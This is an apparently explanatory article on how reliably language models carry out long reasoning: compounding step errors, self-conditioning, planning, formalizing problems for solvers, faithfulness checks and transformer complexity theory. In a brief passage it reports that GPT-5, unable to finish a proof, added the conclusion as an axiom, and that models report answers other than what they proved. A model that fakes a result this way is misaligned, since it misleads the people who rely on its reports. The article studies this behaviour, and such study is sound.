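The same arithmetic can be read more pessimistically, because even with a small error rate, $p^H$ goes to zero as tasks get longer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both readings are mathematically correct, and the disagreement is about whether $p$ will improve fast enough for the tasks people care about.

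Differences between current models compound in this way too. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports results on command-line tasks with six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%, and 47% and 16% of their runs passed all six. (The average is a geometric mean, so its sixth power has to match the overall pass rate. The result illustrates compounding but doesn't test whether the rate stays constant.)

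### A running sum as a test of execution

To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning and no recall from training. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word (the plan), looked up its number and reported the new running total (the state). If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

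The models tested were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, told to give only the total. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns, which by the formula means an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. Larger models went longer without an error. Since the smaller ones could already do a single step, the extra size seems to have improved reliability rather than added a new skill.

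When Sinha and colleagues tested the individual operations, asking only for lookups or only for sums of two numbers, the models were almost perfect over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add supplied numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

#### Errors that cause more errors

An early error would make every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If the error rate were constant, this score would stay level, but it fell as the turns went on.

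One possible cause was the growing length of the text, and another was the influence of the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history is entirely correct, any loss of accuracy must come from length. The smaller models lost some accuracy, but very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose, including in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

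So two of the formula's assumptions fail here, because the error rate rises over the task and one error makes the next more likely. The effect probably isn't limited to running sums. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, although they acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

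Step accuracy also depends on what else is in the context. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records per run without thinking, adding 1 to a counter for each one. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it went wrong in all 20 runs. Serval also raised the counter by 10 once in the model's own history, and in every run the model kept counting from the wrong value.

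#### What thinking changes

Qwen3's thinking models, which write a reasoning trace at each turn, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern because it rewards correct results. Another possible reason they give is that the software deletes earlier traces from the history, so the model works on each turn more independently.

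Prompted chain-of-thought did not have this effect. Gemma 3 models prompted to write steps still did worse after a history containing errors. That experiment is less clean, because the doctored histories had to include artificial reasoning to match the false totals. But if the finding holds up, it is a reason not to apply Sprague and colleagues' results for prompted models to reasoning models.

The formula's remaining assumption, that models never correct themselves, makes it too pessimistic for a model that checks its work. But checking helped unevenly when Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at every turn. Gemma 3 did better at first, then ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

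For longer and less artificial tasks, researchers disagree about how the error rate changes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted METR's data. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

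But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the tasks still going are mostly easy. The failure rate then appears to decline even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and in one METR release they suggest that the rate within a task rises for five frontier models. This finding rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in another release it depends on how METR obtained the human times. The horizon formula is therefore best used to illustrate how errors compound, not to forecast a particular model's performance.

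### How much a model can do in one turn

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They searched for the longest list each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. When answering directly, no model managed more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

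If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. These step accuracies, roughly 99.99% and 99.95%, are too close for any ordinary benchmark to distinguish. The individual figures are rough because cost limited the tests of frontier models to between 20 and 50 samples, but the gap between 6 words and 2,176 is far too large for the small samples to explain.

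A sum is a weak test of long chains because the numbers can be added in any order. A model could add separate groups and combine the results, so a sum of 2,176 words does not necessarily require 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Models answering directly could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again substantially increased the length they could handle.

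Other tests of reasoning models are much less encouraging. *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, requires chains of dependent steps that run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frontier models can do each step on its own, but at the benchmark's release GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) tested eight reasoning models on logical deductions up to 22 steps deep and contexts of up to 62,000 tokens. The accuracy of all eight fell to chance as the deductions got deeper.

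Low scores like these are compatible with the reliability view, because a model that is right on nearly every step can still fail most long problems. With a step accuracy of 97.7%, it would complete a hundred-step chain about 9.8% of the time. But *LongCoT* also requires the model to decide which steps to take, and a deduction problem requires it to find the relevant rules in a long text, so neither result shows how much of the failure comes from execution. Both results do show that a horizon of 2,176 on running sums doesn't carry over to other kinds of work.

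### Planning problems solved in text

Classical planning is a harder test, because the model has to find the steps as well as carry them out. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. Driving a truck from Paris to London, for instance, requires the truck to be in Paris and leaves it in London. Researchers write such problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

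Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems in PDDL, with no tools and one attempt each. A separate program checked every plan. PDDL is a formal language that planners are built to read, so they needed no translation. The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain. For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with random strings.

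| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
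| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so the improvement is recent and very large. Replacing the names in a problem with random ones makes no difference to a planner, but it reduced GPT-5's total from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems. It often recognized a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, which may have helped. But in the four domains that it never recognized, it lost only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with the ordinary names.

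Some of the plans required a striking amount of accurate execution. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for the elevator problem. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would produce a correct plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This takes little search, but the model has to keep accurate track of the blocks over many moves, which an earlier model would have failed to do.

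The overall lead is narrower than the totals suggest. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, scoring roughly half as much as the planner in Rovers. The planners ran on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. Corrêa and colleagues stress this difference in computing resources. They also required only a valid plan, and they consider planners decisively ahead at finding the shortest one.

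Smaller and older models are still unreliable. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, where the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b all did worse when the solution took more than about 25 moves. Most errors came from miscounting the corridor, and some traces repeated the same move until they reached the token limit. Monti and colleagues first suggested a fundamental constraint on planning ahead, but in the published abstract they instead suggest "non-recoverable error accumulation", which is close to Sinha and colleagues' diagnosis.

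The corridor was drawn with identical characters, so the models had to count symbols that look alike, while PDDL names every object and location. That difference, along with the difference in models, probably accounts for part of the contrast with the long plans in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment.

There is also some direct evidence that training and scale improve execution more than search. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models with longer traces got better at judging whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. They hardly improved at judging which states are reachable, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. These results fit the reliability view, but only for execution, and they may not hold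 for the largest models.

### Why not use an interpreter?

The obvious objection to the running-sum experiment is that nobody needs a language model to do it. The state is a single number, and the whole task is one line of Python:

```python
total = sum(values[word] for word in words)
```

An interpreter runs it without error and with very little compute, however long the list. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compares models with ordinary programs on formal-language problems. The programs solved every problem correctly in under a millisecond, while the models' success fell as the problems required more computation. Even if GPT-5 makes only one error in 10,000 steps, which is impressive for a language model, it is far less reliable than a calculator.

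Sinha and colleagues reply that reasoning is "often fuzzy and not always easy to implement as a tool". Their example is an agent booking a flight, which has to check the times and the baggage allowance, read reviews of the airline, apply any discounts and then weigh cost against travel time. Software can compare the prices, but no standard program decides whether a complaint about a delay matters to this passenger. The model has to carry out some of the steps itself and keep track of the results, so its reliability matters however good the tools are.

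This is a good reason to want reliable models, but it does not justify doing exact calculations in text when a program is available. The running-sum experiment is also limited evidence for this view, because its dictionary task shows that models can repeat an exact operation thousands of times, not that they judge the hundredth review as well as the first. Sinha and colleagues themselves call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

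They also reply that a model needs to execute reliably to use tools at all. In the corridor puzzles, for example, Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner and a correct PDDL description of the game's rules, so the model had to describe only the particular corridor. Accuracy improved modestly. Syntax errors occurred in only 7 cases over four trials of 80 corridors, and the planner could not make an illegal move. Most of the other failures came from valid PDDL that described the wrong corridor, because the model still had to count the corridor's squares.

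## The view that translating the problem is now the hard part

A third view is that solver methods now usually fail because the model mistranslates the problem, as when GPT-5-mini described the corridor incorrectly. An exact solver can't correct these errors, and a model that already calculates well in text gains little from handing the calculation to a solver.

Three probabilities make the argument more precise. Let $u$ be the chance that a model sets a problem up correctly in text, $e$ the chance that it then carries out every step without an error, and $f$ the chance that it writes a correct formalization. If the solver finishes in time, the solver method succeeds with probability $f$ and the text method with probability $ue$, so the solver is better when

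$$f > u e$$

Suppose $u$ is 95%. If $e$ is 60%, as it might be for an older model on a long problem, $f$ only has to exceed 57%. If a reasoning model raises $e$ to 99%, $f$ has to exceed 94%. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably go wrong with either method, so only the extra errors from writing the problem in a formal language count against the solver.

### Why researchers expected formalization to scale

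If a sixteenth person joins a seating puzzle for fifteen, the solver's input grows by one variable and perhaps a few rules, but the number of possible seatings becomes sixteen times as large. Listing $n$ variables and their $d$ possible values takes only about $n + d$ entries, plus a line or so for each rule, but there are up to $d^n$ combinations. Ten variables with ten values take 20 entries to list and have up to ten billion combinations. A model reasoning in text has to search part of this space itself, while a model that only formalizes the problem leaves the search to the solver. The formalizing model's accuracy should therefore fall much less as problems grow.

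Formalization avoids the exponential search, but its accuracy can still fall exponentially with the length of the description. If a model states each rule correctly 97% of the time, it gets all of 20 rules right in 54% of cases and all of 40 rules right in 30%. Errors compound when a model writes many constraints, just as they do when it adds many numbers.

### Scheduling in text, in Python and in Z3

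The main evidence for this view comes from *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 100 problems from each of four domains: finding a meeting time in people's calendars, planning a trip between cities with direct flights, arranging to meet friends around San Francisco, and solving logic grid puzzles. For the three scheduling domains, they wrote out all of each problem's rules by hand and accepted any answer that satisfied them all. For the puzzles, the answer had to match the known solution.

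Six models attempted each problem in three ways: in text, by writing an ordinary Python program, and by writing Python code that calls Z3. Four were reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). The prompt contained one example, which showed only the format. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

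According to the abstract, formalizing did worse than text in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. The body of the paper gives 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, a total of 16. Amonkar and colleagues don't explain the difference. Neither count is strong evidence that text is better. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, text would win at least 15 about 15% of the time and at least 16 about 8% of the time. But earlier work on solvers had mostly reported clear gains, which are missing here. Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest of the six models, did better as a formalizer, as the inequality predicts for a model with a low $e$.

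Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations. This is surprising, because a Python program must contain both the search and the rules, while Z3 needs only the rules. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models see much more general Python in training. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns that a reported success rate can reflect a model's fluency in one modelling language, the strength of the solver, or a checker that accepts wrong solutions. The hand-written rules largely address the last problem, but fluency seems to have mattered a great deal.

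Formalizing also failed to scale as expected. Excluding the calendar problems, which were the easiest, Python formalizers lost more than half their accuracy between the fifth of problems with the fewest constraints and the fifth with the most in 10 of 12 combinations of model and domain, even with revisions. Accuracy also fell steeply when models solved the problems in text. So using a solver did little to keep accuracy from falling as these problems got larger.

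### Errors that produce no error message

Revising the programs removed most crashes and most cases where a program found no plan. The wrong plans remained, because a program that returns a wrong plan gives the model no sign that the program needs revising.

Amonkar and colleagues read 80 failed programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 and sorted the errors into missing constraints, wrongly stated constraints and faulty use of the solver. Most were wrongly stated constraints, including 95% of Qwen3's. Many of these were slips in copying information, such as using 9:16 for a time that should have been 9:18. Missing constraints were uncommon by this count, although the paper's introduction and conclusion put them first.

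One of their sample problems shows how such a slip gets through. James and John need a one-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. James is busy from 11:30 to 12:00 and from 14:30 to 15:00. John has appointments from 9:30 to 11:00 and from 11:30 to 12:00, then two more from 12:30 to 13:30 and from 14:30 to 16:30. The only free hour is 13:30 to 14:30. Now suppose a model writes this program, with times in hours:

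```python
busy = [(11.5, 12), (14.5, 15),                           # James
        (9.5, 11), (11.5, 12), (12.5, 13), (14.5, 16.5)]  # John

for start in [9 + i / 2 for i in range(15)]:
    if all(start + 1 <= b or start >= e for b, e in busy):
        print(start, start + 1)
        break
```

The program prints `13.0 14.0`, which is half an hour too early. The search is correct, but the program has John's third appointment ending at 13 instead of 13.5. It runs and finds a plan, so nothing triggers a revision. Z3 wouldn't catch the error either, since it would return "sat" with the same wrong number.

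The errors are more varied in logic problems. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts them into four categories. The examples in the table all start from the premise "every student who passed got a prize".

| Error | Example | What the solver's output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Everyone who got a prize is a student who passed | Usually nothing |
| Fabrication | Adding that Ana passed | Nothing, unless it conflicts with another premise |
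| Omission | Every student got a prize | Usually nothing; a missing rule may leave several solutions |
| Contradiction | Ana passed, and Ana did not pass | "Unsat", if the system tests the premises on their own |

A contradiction is dangerous if nobody tests for it, because every statement follows from contradictory premises.

One of Kim and colleagues' results suggests that translation is going well, which would count against this view, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and wrote the proofs in the same pass. A third model judged 124 wrong answers of "true" or "false" and classified 95 of them (77%) as resting on faithful translations. But Lean had accepted the proofs, and a valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer. So in each of those 95 cases, the benchmark was faulty,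 the model reported something other than what it had proved, or the judge missed an error. The 124 cases also leave out answers of "uncertain" to questions that the premises settle, which made up roughly three quarters of GPT-5's errors on FOLIO.

A larger gap in the case for this view is that Amonkar and colleagues analyzed only the failed programs, not the failed text answers. A model that copies 13:30 as 13:00 in code might do the same in prose. The error counts show that formalizers fail in translation, but not how many of those errors the models would have avoided by answering in text.

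### What formalizing still offers

The reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens when they formalized the problem than when they solved it in text, except for Qwen3 on the logic puzzles. A person can also read the program and compare John's appointments with the list, which is easier than checking a long search in prose. This advantage disappears when the program only prints an answer that the model already worked out in its trace, which can result from what *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) calls solver-like behaviour.

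Formalizers also scale much better when the description is close to the formal language. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on block-stacking problems in which nearly every phrase corresponded to one line of PDDL. All three scored 20% or less by 30 blocks when planning in text. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 30% at 100 blocks, often adding facts or leaving out goals, but scored 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

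The comparison is not quite fair to models that plan in text. They had to produce a working plan, while Jiang and colleagues gave a formalizer credit if its PDDL file matched the correct one exactly, because the planner ran out of time on larger problems. Formalizing moved the exponential search to the planner, which could not always complete it either.

A short description can also need a very long formalization. One sentence is enough to describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, but the PDDL version has tens of thousands of lines. On problems like this, even the best models sometimes lost more than half of their accuracy as formalizers. When Jiang and colleagues had the models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL, the best ones handled every size tested. So part of the difficulty was producing such long output, which an interpreter can also do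 for the model.

### Training a model to formalize

General-purpose reasoning models mostly learn to reach answers, so training them to formalize might raise $f$. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to do this. The model has ten turns. At each turn it either runs a script in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, and gets Z3's output, or gives its final answer. To test whether a claim follows from the premises, it can check the premises both alone and combined with the claim's negation. The claim follows if Z3 returns "sat" for the first check and "unsat" for the second.

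For training data, they had DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempt each training problem several times in the same setup. They kept an attempt as a demonstration only if it reached the right answer and included a script that ran, wasn't trivial and mentioned enough of the problem. Of 14,307 attempts, 10,785 qualified. The Qwen models first learned to imitate these demonstrations, then to prefer them to attempts that failed or gave a right answer with weak support from the solver.

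Ganguly and colleagues tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each.

| Model size | Accuracy per attempt, before and after | All four attempts right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6%, 97.0% | 64.1%, 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8%, 97.7% | 85.8%, 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1%, 99.5% | 97.7%, 98.6% |

The smallest model gained most on the six hardest reasoning benchmarks, where its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 93.1%. The share of its Z3 calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%, and it used about a third fewer tokens.

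One FOLIO problem shows what changed. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise says that a rabbit can't be a turtle. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model added that rule itself:

```
(assert (=> RockieRabbit (not RockieTurtle)))
(assert (=> RockieSquirrel (not RockieTurtle)))
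```

Z3 then correctly ruled out a turtle, and the model answered "false". The trained model also tried adding rules that made the animals distinct, but it tested both the claim and its negation and got "unsat" for each. It concluded that the added rules had made the premises contradictory, removed those rules, and answered "uncertain".

The solver helped here only because the added rules contradicted the premises. It would not have flagged an invented rule that was consistent with everything else. Adding an unstated rule is also sometimes necessary. In the seating puzzle, the model has to add that two people can't share a chair. In the Rockie problem, it must not add that rabbits aren't turtles, even though this is common knowledge. Which rules the model should add depends on the conventions of each kind of problem, and Z3 has no access to these.

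*Sequent-Prover* is good evidence that training makes solver use more reliable, but it provides less evidence about faithful translation. Its test for whether a script mentions enough of the problem only requires a quarter of the problem's main words to appear, so a script with the right names but a reversed rule would pass. Dropping this test and the triviality test barely changed the smallest model's accuracy after imitation training, which was 58.3% on five hard benchmarks without them and 58.5% with them. Training on the final answers alone gave 40.7%. The gain evidently came from training on complete solver sessions, not from the filters meant to remove poor formalizations.

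Ganguly and colleagues also ran every comparison with the solver available. They did not test the same models reasoning in text, so their results can't show whether a trained formalizer would reverse the pattern that Amonkar and colleagues found.

### Checking that a formalization is faithful

A model can reach the right answer from a wrong translation. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already said "the last summer Olympics", which made the proof trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct, and the judge did not flag the mistranslation. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof in a separate second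 stage, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Comparing the two stages immediately revealed the added axiom. GPT-5 added axioms in this way in 107 cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in only one.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to check whether a formal version matches the original text. One translates the formal version into English without seeing the original, and the other compares the two English texts. A single model shown both the original and the formal version can miss differences, because a model that has just read the original tends to interpret the formal version as matching it.

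In their example, a program should remove the front element of a list `a` and return the result as `c`. The formal specification was `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, which keeps the first element and drops the last. A program that does this passes verification, since the verifier compares it only with the specification. The blind translation described a list containing "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected the mismatch.

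Across four formal languages, the method raised the judges' accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful versions, from about 80–84% to 88–93%. Roughly half of that gain came from telling the judge which differences matter and which are harmless, and the rest came from the two-step procedure. When the judge also saw the formal version, the second step no longer helped the strongest judge. Most of the faults in the test were deliberate edits, such as a negated statement or a changed number, and the mistakes models make on their own may be harder to find.

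In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English and formalizes that English again. The solver Z3 then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at first produced equivalent versions for 45% to 67% of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The share rose to between 79% and 86% when a model diagnosed which translation step had gone wrong and only that step was redone.

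The repair loop, however, is designed only to make the two formalizations agree, and they can agree without being faithful to the original rule. If the first translation drops a condition, the English back-translation will lack it too, and the second formalization will match the first. After repair, a separate language model compared the original rules with their back-translations. It flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed the test as unrelated to or in conflict with the original, compared with 29% of those that had failed. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, but far from a guarantee.

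Some errors are easier to catch by testing the formal statement than by reading it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a direct judgement, a back-translation, numerical tests of mathematical formulas, and a check for statements that are only vacuously true. A formula with a wrong sign will usually fail a numerical test, even if it looks plausible to a judge. Few legal rules or scheduling requests can be tested this way.

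*Position* (2026) argues for keeping the solver despite these difficulties, because a solver rules out errors in everything after the translation, while a model acting as judge can only make them less likely. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) generates many candidate translations and filters out those that fail an approximate test of equivalence with the original sentence. It also notes that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a sentence may have no single correct formal version.

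## Whether transformers are limited in principle

Much of the argument over text reasoning depends on why models make execution errors. Nearly every large language model is a transformer. If transformers cannot carry out long calculations exactly, no amount of training will make written steps as reliable as an interpreter. If they can, the errors come from how the models are trained, and better training might remove them.

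Computer scientists have answered much of this question with proofs. A transformer very probably cannot solve some simple step-by-step problems at every length if it has to answer at once, but it can if it writes out its steps. A few people have also built transformers that run programs without errors.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer attaches a list of numbers to each token, and each layer updates every list. A layer first applies attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at one position matches the "keys" computed at the others. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately.

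A transformer does more total computation on a longer input because the input has more positions. But it processes all the positions within a layer in parallel, and only the layers run in sequence. A model with 40 layers therefore performs only 40 sequential rounds of computation before it outputs a token.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, explains why researchers compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. Depth therefore measures how many operations must run one after another, much as the number of layers does in a transformer.

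TC0 is the most important class here. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length $n$, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of $n$. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of its inputs are 1) and may have any number of inputs. These are the problems that many simple counting units, working in parallel, can solve in a fixed number of steps.

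Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that TC0 contains both addition and multiplication of numbers with any number of digits. So when a model gets a long product wrong in a direct answer, being limited to TC0 can't be the reason.

Theorists showed in the early 2020s that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC0. The intuition is that attention mostly adds and compares numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from this result.

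The result requires a limit on numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal allow each number roughly $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$, just enough to record a position in the input or a count across it. With unlimited precision, one number could store the whole history of a computation and the argument would fail. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for fixed precision, placing such transformers within AC0, which has no MAJORITY gates. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether the number of 1s in an arbitrarily long string of bits is odd or even.

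### Following swaps among five objects

The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0 is tracking five objects through a series of swaps, which is easy to do by hand. Objects A to E start in positions 1 to 5. Each step swaps the contents of two positions, and the task is to work out where every object ends up.

| Swap positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
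| 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| 2 and 5 | B | E | C | D | A |
| 1 and 3 | C | E | B | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | B | E | A |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. If positions 2 and 5 had been swapped before positions 1 and 2, E would have been in position 1 after those two moves instead of B.

Combining consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement provides a shortcut, though. The first two swaps move the object in position 2 to 1, the one in 5 to 2 and the one in 1 to 5. The last two exchange 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Applying these two rearrangements in order gives C D B E A again. Combining four swaps takes two rounds, a thousand takes ten and a million takes twenty.

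This puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The task is also complete for NC1, meaning that a simple translation turns any other problem in the class into a sequence of rearrangements. If TC0 circuits could follow the swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Li and colleagues say it is widely conjectured that the classes differ, and Amiri and colleagues point out that this is unproven. The conclusion that a transformer can't follow the swaps without written steps depends on this conjecture.

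Five is the smallest number of objects for which this happens. The rearrangements of four objects break down into a few stages within which order doesn't matter, and constant-depth circuits can handle those stages by counting, but the rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way.

This theorem concerns a transformer whose weights and number of layers stay the same for inputs of every length. It implies that every such model fails at some input length, but it does not give that length for a particular model. A million swaps need only twenty rounds of combining, so if five layers were enough for a round, a model with a hundred layers could in principle follow them in a direct answer. The theorem therefore does not explain errors on a short list of swaps.

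### What written steps add

A model that writes the arrangement after each swap no longer needs the shortcut. For each new line, it finds the previous arrangement and the next swap, then exchanges two letters. This takes the same small amount of work however long the list is. Each token gets its own forward pass, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the text.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved by construction that constant-size transformers can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing derivations in ordinary mathematical notation. Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out, in general, how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write for an input of length $n$.

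| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems in L (solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$) |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every finite-state machine, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly P (solvable by an ordinary algorithm in polynomial time) |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can do the swap task with 120 states, one for each possible order of the five objects. A linear number of chain-of-thought steps is enough for a transformer to do the same task, but Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number would help.

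The proof that written steps are this powerful uses a transformer to imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one cell at a time. Each written token stands for one step of the machine. The difficult part is memory, because the transformer can't edit its earlier text. To find out what is in a cell, it has to look back to the step when the head last visited that cell.

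The location of the Turing machine's head is the sum of all its moves left and right, but attention computes averages, so after $i$ tokens the transformer has the location divided by $i$. If the head is at cell 6 after 10 tokens and again after 15, the two records are 0.6 and 0.4, which don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also storing $1/i$. The pairs (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.0667) are both multiples of (6, 1), and the normalization that transformers already apply to their internal numbers removes the difference in scale. A query for cell 6 then matches both records exactly, and doesn't match the records for any other cell.

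Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using circuits. A transformer of constant depth and constant precision that writes $T$ steps can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can compute, at roughly one gate per step. Their result allows the size of the internal lists to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the circuit to differ for each input length.

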